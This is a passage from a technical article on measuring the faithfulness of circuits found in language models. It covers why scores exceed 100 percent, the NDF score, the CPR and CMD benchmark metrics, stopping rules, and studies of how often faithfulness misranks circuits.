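|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | After the politician signed the bill | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | The guitarist knew the song | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | After the politician signed the bill | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | The guitarist knew the song | 179 | 0.07 |

For the faithfulness test, the researchers also added every feature in the model's earliest layers to each circuit, because many of those features only detect a particular word.

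Selecting features by absolute effect avoids the simplest cause of scores above 100 percent, a search that discards whatever lowers the score. But it can still miss negative contributions spread over many weak features. Suppose two features each add 1 to a logit difference and twenty others each subtract 0.05, for a total of 1. A threshold of 0.1 keeps only the first two, so the circuit scores 200 percent. If contributions add linearly, a score of 3.48 means the omitted ones sum to −2.48 times the full model's gain.

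Hanna and Mueller give this kind of explanation. They think the circuit probably lacks many important features that favour the garden-path reading. Leaving out such features would raise the score only if the full model favours the garden-path reading less than the empty circuit does. They don't report either logit difference, so it's unclear whether the omission would raise or lower the score. Pythia-70m prefers the garden-path reading on these sentences, but the empty circuit might prefer it even more. If it doesn't, the missing features must mostly favour the other reading.

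As they lowered the threshold, the score approached 1 slowly, sometimes moving away from it. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because any circuit's score must approach 1 as the circuit grows into the full model. They also selected features by their effect on probabilities but measured faithfulness with logits. This mismatch might have contributed, because a feature can change a logit difference a lot while barely changing two small probabilities.

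The average may also hide large differences between sentences. Hanna and Mueller scored each sentence separately, then averaged the scores over only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 sentences had scored exactly 1 and the last had scored 60.5, the average would still be 3.48.

The score of 3.48 is further from 1 than the other three, including the low scores of 0.07 and 0.23. Hanna and Mueller treat large deviations in either direction as signs of missing features. They note that 0.20 is similar to what Marks and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, and they expected the larger Gemma model to need more features. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand.

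They have better evidence than the faithfulness score that the features they labelled matter. On the "signed the bill" sentences, they switched off Pythia's object detectors and strongly activated its subject detectors, which reversed the model's preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Similar interventions also worked on about 16,000 other sentences.

### Three exam questions

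Small denominators are easiest to see when researchers look for a circuit that explains a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For each question, they made an altered prompt that kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They gave connections outside the circuit the values they have on this altered prompt. If every connection takes its value from the altered prompt, the model's output is the same as on that prompt, so this output sets the score's zero point.

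The table shows three marketing questions. Performance here is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The last column gives the score that Wu and Barez propose as a replacement.

| Question | Edges in circuit | Full model | Full model on altered prompt | Circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
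| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the gap between the original and altered prompts is only 0.12. The circuit's performance is higher than the full model's by a modest 0.14, but dividing by 0.12 turns that into an overshoot of more than 100 percentage points.

On question 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so the denominator is −0.22. The circuit does worse than the full model by 0.08, which makes the numerator even more negative and the score greater than 1. A circuit with a performance of 0.50, better than the model's on the altered prompt, would score −0.5. A score above 1 still means that the circuit exaggerates the effect of reading the question, but here that effect is to lower performance, so the score doesn't mean that the circuit outperformed the model.

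Question 3 has a larger denominator, 0.43, and the circuit does fail on it. The model answers correctly with high confidence, while the circuit gives the right option less probability than the average wrong one. The score is so far below zero partly because the model already performs well on the altered prompt, and Wu and Barez suggest that the model might favour options in certain positions. The simple ratio, which leaves out the altered prompt, would be only −0.14.

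Recalculating from the rounded entries gives 2.17, 1.36 and −1.53, slightly different from the published scores, presumably because Wu and Barez used unrounded values.

Scores outside 0 to 1 also occur when researchers average over whole datasets. Rai and colleagues tested circuits found on one version of a task on other versions of it. Their 817 scores ranged from −0.85 to 2.49, and 125 were below 0 or above 1. They note that the score's denominator can be small, and advise comparing any drop in the score with the model's accuracy on that version of the task.

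### Averaging before or after dividing

With many prompts, researchers can average the performances and then divide, or calculate a score for each prompt and average the scores. The two methods can give very different results. The table uses three invented prompts, with each gain measured from the empty circuit.

| Prompt | Full model's gain | Circuit's gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
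| B | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average of the three scores | – | – | 227% |
| Ratio of the average gains | 2.7 | 2.57 | 95% |

The ratio of averages is an average of the prompts' scores, weighted by each prompt's share of the full model's total gain. Prompt C has a weight of about 1 percent, compared with 33 percent in the plain average.

This is why Miller and colleagues got higher scores for the indirect-object circuit when they averaged the prompts' percentages. Several prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one score of 20,000 percent raises the average by about 20 percentage points. But outliers can't fully explain why the circuit scored above 100 percent at the edge level, because its median score was also well over 100 percent.

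The ratio of averages still lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Miller and colleagues found signs of this in the indirect-object circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Dividing the average absolute gap between circuit and model by the model's average absolute gain would prevent errors from cancelling and keep a prompt with a tiny gain from dominating the score.

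### When an extreme score is an artefact

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts might fit some of them badly, which could explain the extreme scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested this explanation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (a different Wu from the co-author of *Query Circuits*). They found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − f|, which is 0 for a perfect match.

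Most prompts of one type had low unfaithfulness with circuits of about 826 edges, but for one prompt it was about 20. That prompt's unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges and rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. An unfaithfulness of 80 means a faithfulness score of either 81 or −79.

Wu and colleagues checked whether these circuits were really so bad by comparing unfaithfulness with the raw gap between circuit and model, before any division. Prompts on which the full model had a small gain tended to have high unfaithfulness but small raw gaps, so the extreme values came mostly from dividing by a number close to zero. The pattern generally held across three tasks and two models, although many of the correlations weren't statistically significant. On one task, the raw gap rose and then fell as the model's gain increased, so the researchers left out the prompts with the largest gains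 when checking that trend.

They also asked why the raw gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the model's gain. Their edge scores suggest that the most important edges contribute much less on prompts where the gain is small, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as they do on other prompts. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of what produces the answer.

Suppose that edge contributions add, and that a circuit's edges contribute 4 on one prompt and 0.11 on another, while the omitted edges contribute −0.1 on both. The full model's totals are then 3.9 and 0.01. The circuit exceeds the full model by 0.1 on each prompt, but its faithfulness scores are 103 percent and 1,100 percent.

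Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign. That seems right for the size of the scores, since a gap of 0.1 isn't a catastrophic failure. But the circuit explains the second prompt less well, because the edges it leaves out nearly cancel the ones it includes.

They explain the sudden rise from 0.267 by saying that a circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. A larger circuit may resemble the model more closely over the whole task and still be further from it on that prompt. They therefore propose a pessimistic version of the measure, the worst unfaithfulness at the current circuit size or any larger one. For sets of prompts, they prefer the ratio of averages because it is less sensitive to prompts with small gains and matches how most searches add up each edge's effects over all the prompts.

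### Normalized Deviation Faithfulness

Wu and Barez changed the score itself. Their Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, or NDF, adapts a distance score from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues to individual circuits. In the notation used for ordinary faithfulness, it is

NDF(C) = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

This equals 1 − min(|1 − f(C)|, 1). The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and falls as the circuit moves away from it in either direction. It is 0 whenever the gap between the circuit and the model is at least as large as the gap between the model and the empty circuit.

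NDF is symmetric, so ordinary scores of 0.68 and 1.32 both become 0.68. A search can't raise its score by leaving out negative components once the circuit has matched the model, and a negative denominator doesn't make a shortfall look like a success. NDF is also bounded, so an outlier among 100 prompts can change the average by at most 0.01. Wu and Barez found that ordinary faithfulness mostly stayed between 0 and 1 on the indirect-object task but fluctuated widely with circuit size on astronomy questions, even when averaged over 152 of them.

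Because NDF is symmetric, it does not show the direction of the error. A value of 0.68 could mean that the circuit lacks helpful components or that it lacks opposing ones, and the two problems need different repairs.

The cut-off loses even more information, because ordinary scores of 2.15, −1.57 and 81 all become 0, the same score as the empty circuit. If a search improves the ordinary score from 81 to 3, NDF stays at 0. NDF also still depends on the denominator. The circuit is 0.14 away from the model on question 1 and 1.09 away on question 3, yet both get 0. If question 1 had the same denominator as question 3, its NDF would be 0.67. NDF therefore limits the effect of a small denominator, but it doesn't show whether the circuit's error was large.

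Cutting off negative values raises the average for bad circuits as well. Random circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions, because some of them came close to the model by chance. The main result of Wu and Barez is an average NDF of about 0.6 with only 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the model. They generated nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from each version and kept the one that scored best on the original. Choosing the best of several circuits raises the score by itself, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 at that size.

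They also tested whether a high NDF indicates a more useful circuit. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they found ten circuits per prompt and switched off the gender-related features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the highest-scoring circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. NDF is therefore somewhat useful, but they didn't run the same comparison with ordinary faithfulness, so the test doesn't show that NDF is the better guide.

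*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit for circuit research. The toolkit keeps the sign and size of the ordinary score but marks the result as invalid when the denominator is negative or too close to zero. Question 2 would get no score, question 3 would keep its −1.57, and whether question 1 got a score would depend on the chosen limit. This method preserves the direction of the error, but researchers need to report how many prompts they excluded, because those may be the prompts where support and opposition nearly cancel, which are particularly relevant to a study of negative components.

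### Finding the cause of an overshoot

Researchers can distinguish omitted opposition from a denominator problem in five steps:

1. Record the performance of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit on every prompt before dividing anything.
2. Check the sign of the denominator. If it is negative, a score above 1 means that the circuit did worse than the full model, so there is no real overshoot to explain.
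3. Compare the raw gap between circuit and model with the model's typical gain on the task. If the gap is small by that standard, the denominator has inflated the score.
4. Recalculate the score as a ratio of averages and find the median score. If the overshoot disappears from both, a few prompts with small denominators probably caused it.
5. If the overshoot remains, add omitted components with negative effects back to the circuit in groups, including weak ones, and compare them with random groups of the same size. If the score falls towards 1 only for the negative groups, omitted opposition is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the circuit may instead have lost information that interferes with its helpful components.

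Both causes can be present on the same prompt. In the earlier additive example with a peak score of 1,000 percent, the denominator was only 1, and the raw gap of 9 came from real opposing components that the circuit left out, whereas the prompt that scored 1,100 percent had a raw gap of only 0.1.

For the garden-path circuit, the first four steps would require only three logit differences for each of the 24 sentences. These steps would show whether the score of 3.48 reflects most of the sentences or only one or two.

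## Two benchmark scores, for performance and for match to the full model

A faithfulness score describes one circuit of one size. To compare search methods, researchers need to know how each method's circuits do across many sizes, and they must decide whether a score above 100 percent counts as success or error. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues score each method on a series of circuits of different sizes. They report two scores because they think a score above 100 percent is good for one purpose and bad for another.

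### How the two scores work

Some researchers use faithfulness to find components that improve performance on a task. Others want every component with a measurable effect, including those that make performance worse. Mueller and colleagues point out that many studies mix the two aims, for example by searching for effects in either direction and then treating a higher score as better. They therefore split faithfulness into the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

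CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, where k is the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit. C_k is the circuit the method finds at that size, and f is normalized faithfulness. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform the task well and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, even when the behaviour is undesirable. Wu and Barez based their bounded score for single prompts on CMD.

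Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the edges. They estimate the area with the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring values and multiplies by the distance between their sizes.

Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, the rule gives them very different weights. The circuit with half the edges accounts for 40 percent of the result, and the full model, which always scores 1, accounts for another 25 percent. The four smallest circuits together account for 1.4 percent. A method whose circuits score 0 at every size up to 1 percent of the edges, and match the model perfectly from 2 percent onwards, would still have an excellent CMD of 0.014.

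*Slaying the Hydra* criticizes this weighting because researchers usually want small circuits. It compares two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, the circuit recovers the behaviour with few components, while in the second it needs more components and then overshoots. The second curve gets the better score on both CPR and CMD. The first does better on the paper's alternative, the circuit recognition score, which measures the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale.

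### Results above 1

EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, had the best average on both scores. The table shows its results on the public test sets.

| Task | Model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Indirect objects | Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |
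| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects (multiple choice) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Colours of objects (multiple choice) | Gemma-2 2B | 1.64 | 0.06 |
| Colours of objects (multiple choice) | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| Science questions, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.22 |

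Random circuits had a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32, which is about what a method would get if every circuit except the full model scored 0. Methods that select whole nodes had a poor CMD, from 0.18 to 0.69, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

Gemma's CPR of 3.20 on indirect objects is an average over circuit sizes. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the other nine circuits have a weighted average of about 3.9. Yet the same edge scores also give a CMD of 0.04, which is close to a perfect match. The way edges are ranked can by itself determine whether a circuit overshoots threefold or matches the full model. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues take the edges with the highest signed scores, so the negative ones come last. For CMD, they ignore the sign and take the edges with the largest effects.

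When both scores come from the same circuits, they also show how much of the error is overshoot. The area above 1 raises both CPR and CMD, while the area below 1 lowers CPR and raises CMD, so

area above 1 = (CPR + CMD − 1) / 2

This calculation doesn't work for EAP-IG, because its two scores come from different circuits. UGS trains a mask over the edges and gives every edge a positive score, so both sorting rules produce the same order and the calculation works. On the colour questions in Qwen, UGS had a CPR of 1.17 and a CMD of 0.20, so about 0.185 of the CMD comes from the area above 1 and only about 0.015 from the area below. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, UGS had a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, which leaves no measurable area above 1.

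In their competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that sorting edges by size of effect isn't always the best way to match the model. It can select too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. They instead filled a fixed share of the circuit with the strongest positive edges, then chose the rest by size of effect. On validation data, this cut the CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 0.041 to 0.022 but raised Gemma's from 0.056 to 0.061. The best share differed between tasks and models, so they had to tune it each time.

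Nikankin and colleagues also tried filtering out edges whose estimated effects didn't have a reliable sign. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of edges had a positive estimated effect in some samples of the data and a negative one in others. For indirect objects in Qwen, the filtering improved the CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened the CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. Some of the discarded edges were probably needed to match the full model, even though their average effect was uncertain.

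### The scores on the three-head model

In the three-head model, P supplies the answer, N opposes it and B takes over if P is missing. Suppose that a search adds the heads one at a time, and that each head is a third of the model. In the order P, N, B, the faithfulness values are 0, 1.5, 1 and 1, starting from the empty circuit. The trapezoidal rule gives

CPR = ⅓ × (0.75 + 1.25 + 1) = 1.00

The distances from 1 are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so

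CMD = ⅓ × (0.75 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.33

The table gives the results for all six orders.

| Order | Faithfulness with one, two and three heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, N, B | 150%, 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| P, B, N | 150%, 150%, 100% | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| B, P, N | 100%, 150%, 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B, N, P | 100%, 67%, 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| N, P, B | 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| N, B, P | 0%, 67%, 100% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

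The order P, N, B correctly ranks the heads by the absolute size of their contributions in the full model, which are 3, −1 and 0. CPR is highest for P, B, N, which puts the negative head last, after a backup head that writes nothing. That is reasonable if the aim is performance, but P, N, B is the correct ranking and its CPR is no higher than that of B, P, N, which starts with the backup head.

CMD penalizes P, B, N for its longer overshoot, as intended. But it doesn't separate P, N, B from B, P, N either, and it gives the best score to B, N, P, which adds the main head last. {B} scores exactly 100 percent while {P} overshoots, and CMD doesn't account for the fact that B is active only because the test removed P.

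A plain average of the three circuits' distances from 1 gives the same tie and the same winner. If we instead draw straight lines between the points and measure the exact area, P, N, B comes first with 0.22, ahead of B, N, P with 0.28. But this advantage comes from the line between 0 and 150 percent, which crosses 100 percent at a size that no circuit has.

### Rules for choosing one circuit

Researchers can use CPR and CMD to compare methods, but to explain a behaviour they still have to pick one circuit. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked for circuits that detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. They started with the 100 edges that had the largest estimated effects and added 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99 and 101 percent. In four models, this produced circuits of 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

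Two studies used a minimum score of 85 percent, which both credit to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's 2024 work on EAP-IG. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns, and took the smallest circuit that reached the minimum. That circuit contained 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in three other models. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied the same minimum to circuits for refusal and sycophancy. They call values above 100 percent overshoot and report them uncapped.

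Either rule can stop the search too early when the curve rises past 1 and then falls back. The next table uses two invented models whose components don't interact. Their contributions are 60, 40, 30, −20 and −10 in model A, and 60, 45, 25, −20 and −10 in model B. The search adds the components with the largest effects first.

| Components in circuit | Faithfulness in model A | Faithfulness in model B |
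|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 105% |
| 3 | 130% | 130% |
| 4 | 110% | 110% |
| 5 (full model) | 100% | 100% |

In model A, the 99-to-101 rule stops the search at two components because the omitted contributions of 30, −20 and −10 cancel out. In model B, the score jumps over the interval, so the search continues while the score is above 101 and returns the full model. The two models are nearly the same, but model A's circuit is less than half the size of model B's. Adding many edges at a time makes such jumps more likely.

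The 85 percent rule stops at two components in both models. It is less sensitive to small changes, but it always stops on the score's first rise, so it rarely includes weaker negative components. It can also leave out far more than 15 percent of the helpful contributions. In the earlier additive example, where contributions of 10 and −9 leave a total of 1, a circuit with helpful contributions of only 0.85 would pass.

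In the three-head model, if P comes first, the 85 percent rule returns {P}, which scores 150 percent. The 99-to-101 rule then returns the correct pair, {P, N}, if N comes second, and the full model if B comes second. If B comes first, both rules return {B}. Under the pessimistic measure from Wu, Tonin and Cevher, a circuit is scored by the worst mismatch at its own size or any larger one, so {B} would fail because the next circuit scores 150 or 67 percent. This measure could also require a very large circuit in a model where opposing effects are spread over many weak components.

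The studies have evidence besides the stopping rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues found separate circuits for eight sentence templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 245 edges that appeared in at least five of these circuits scored an average of about 100 percent across all the templates, which makes a coincidental match less likely. But their score averages a ratio over individual prompts, so small denominators can still distort it. Punzo and colleagues also averaged over prompts, but they searched only with sentence pairs where the full model's margin, the denominator of their score, was above 0.5. They repeated the search with three samples of the data and got very similar circuits.

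Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the effects of both keeping and removing a circuit. Keeping one set of 3,000 edges recovered 103.0 percent of an internal signal for sycophancy, but removing those edges destroyed only 87.3 percent. If the edges' contributions were additive, the two figures would be equal. The gap of nearly 16 points shows that the components interact, but not whether backups, negative components or something else are responsible. A researcher who looked only at the 103.0 percent would think the circuit was complete.

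Their refusal results also include a curve that falls before it reaches the minimum. Circuits found directly from input to output scored 74.4 percent with 8,699 edges and 71.1 percent with 10,699.

### Whether better scores find truer circuits

To check whether a high score means a method has found the right components, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to use a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, then used AUC to measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

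| Method | AUC on the known circuit | CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (inputs version) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD in GPT-2 small but does much worse than guessing at finding the edges of the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation is second best at finding those edges, despite having by far the worst CMD in the table. The columns come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, so the comparison isn't a direct test of CMD. It does suggest that a method's CMD on one model is a poor predictor of whether it finds the right edges in another.

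In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested the scores more directly by checking whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can get the higher faithfulness score. They used ten small models with known circuits and four tasks with published circuits: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms.

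Their experiment had three steps:

1. They made alternative circuits by replacing between one component and 75 percent of the known or published circuit with components from outside it. They also collected circuits from four search methods.
2. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, mainly by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
3. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, using resample ablation. (For comparing years, they counted correct answers.) The circuit with the higher rate was the better one.

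They call a pair of circuits misranked if the worse one ranks higher on faithfulness. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, leaving out comparisons with the original circuit. The first two rows combine counts across tasks.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, in models with known circuits | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Edited, in tasks with published circuits | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
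| From searches, in models with known circuits | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| From searches, in tasks with published circuits | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

Edited circuits could also rank above the original ones. In one of the models with known circuits, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit and the true one in the wrong order 72 percent of the time, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Mean ablation did worse than zero ablation on indirect objects, where comparisons with the published circuit went wrong 34 percent of the time under mean ablation and 4 percent under zero ablation.

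The high rates for mean and zero ablation need some caution because the researchers always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. A misranking in those columns could mean that the method is misleading, or just that it ranks the pair differently from resampling. The resampling column doesn't have this problem, but many of its errors are small. Among search results in models with known circuits, the median loss was 0.11 percentage points, and only 2 of 1,310 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Losses were larger among edited circuits in these models, where 1,138 of 4,787 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

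Changing the score didn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also ranked circuits by logit difference. This gives the same order as normalized faithfulness if researchers average before dividing and the denominator is positive. Circuits rank higher under this score when they overshoot the full model's logit difference. Among circuits found by search in models with known circuits, logit difference misranked 21.7 percent of pairs under resampling, compared with 8.7 percent for KL divergence. In the tasks with published circuits, the two scores did about equally badly.

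The researchers blame what they call context distortion, meaning that ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the remaining components. They took 100 misranked pairs from the searches and restored the normal signals on some of the ablated connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, and that still worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so some successes may be luck, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuits couldn't compute themselves. But for 60 pairs, restoring only about 5 percent of the groups of connections they tested corrected the ranking, so a few missing inputs can be enough to change it.

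The measure of a better circuit tests behaviour and not mechanism, a limit that Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A circuit can therefore score higher without being closer to the true circuit. In the three-head model, {P} and {B} would tie because both favour the right answer. Some circuits from the searches agreed with the model more often than the true circuit did. In one model, the true circuit agreed 97.8 percent of the time, while the circuits from EAP-IG averaged 100 percent.

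### Negative and backup heads in models with known circuits

The ten models come from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 85 small transformers trained to carry out known programs and one trained on a simplified indirect-object circuit. The models have extra attention heads that aren't part of the intended circuit. Training continued until the models passed two tests perfectly on validation data. Swapping a circuit component's output between prompts had to change the answer as expected from the program, and swapping the output of a component outside the circuit had to leave the answer unchanged.

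This training doesn't obviously encourage negative or backup heads, but it doesn't rule them out. A head outside the circuit could lower the right answer's logit without changing the model's top answer. A silent backup could also pass, because swapping its output has no effect while the main component works. It is an open question whether the ten models contain such heads. Geng and colleagues left out the collection's indirect-object model because they hadn't managed to convert its circuit into an equivalent set of edges.

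If the models have no negative or backup heads, the misranking in them must have other causes, such as differences in how circuits react to replaced inputs. Faithfulness would then be unreliable even in models without the components that cause most of the trouble in GPT-2 small. The misranking rates in these models would not show how much worse those components make the problem, and a search method that did well on these models might still fail on one with backup heads.

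The higher rates in the tasks with published circuits fit the idea that negative and backup heads add to the problem, since GPT-2 small has both. But the two groups also differ in their tasks and in the circuits compared, and Geng and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one cause.

On the indirect-object task under mean ablation, KL divergence misranked 61 of 180 comparisons between the published circuit and an edited one, while logit difference misranked 9. We would expect this if the published circuit's logit difference overshoots the full model's. Damaging the circuit slightly would then lower its logit difference towards the full model's, so its predictions would match the model's more closely even though it gave the model's answer less often. Geng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

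One could test this directly by training pairs of models on the same known program, with a negative head and a backup head built into only one model of each pair. Comparing the misranking rates would show how much those heads add to misranking. Because the circuit is known, one could also check whether CPR, CMD or either stopping rule leads a search to include those heads.
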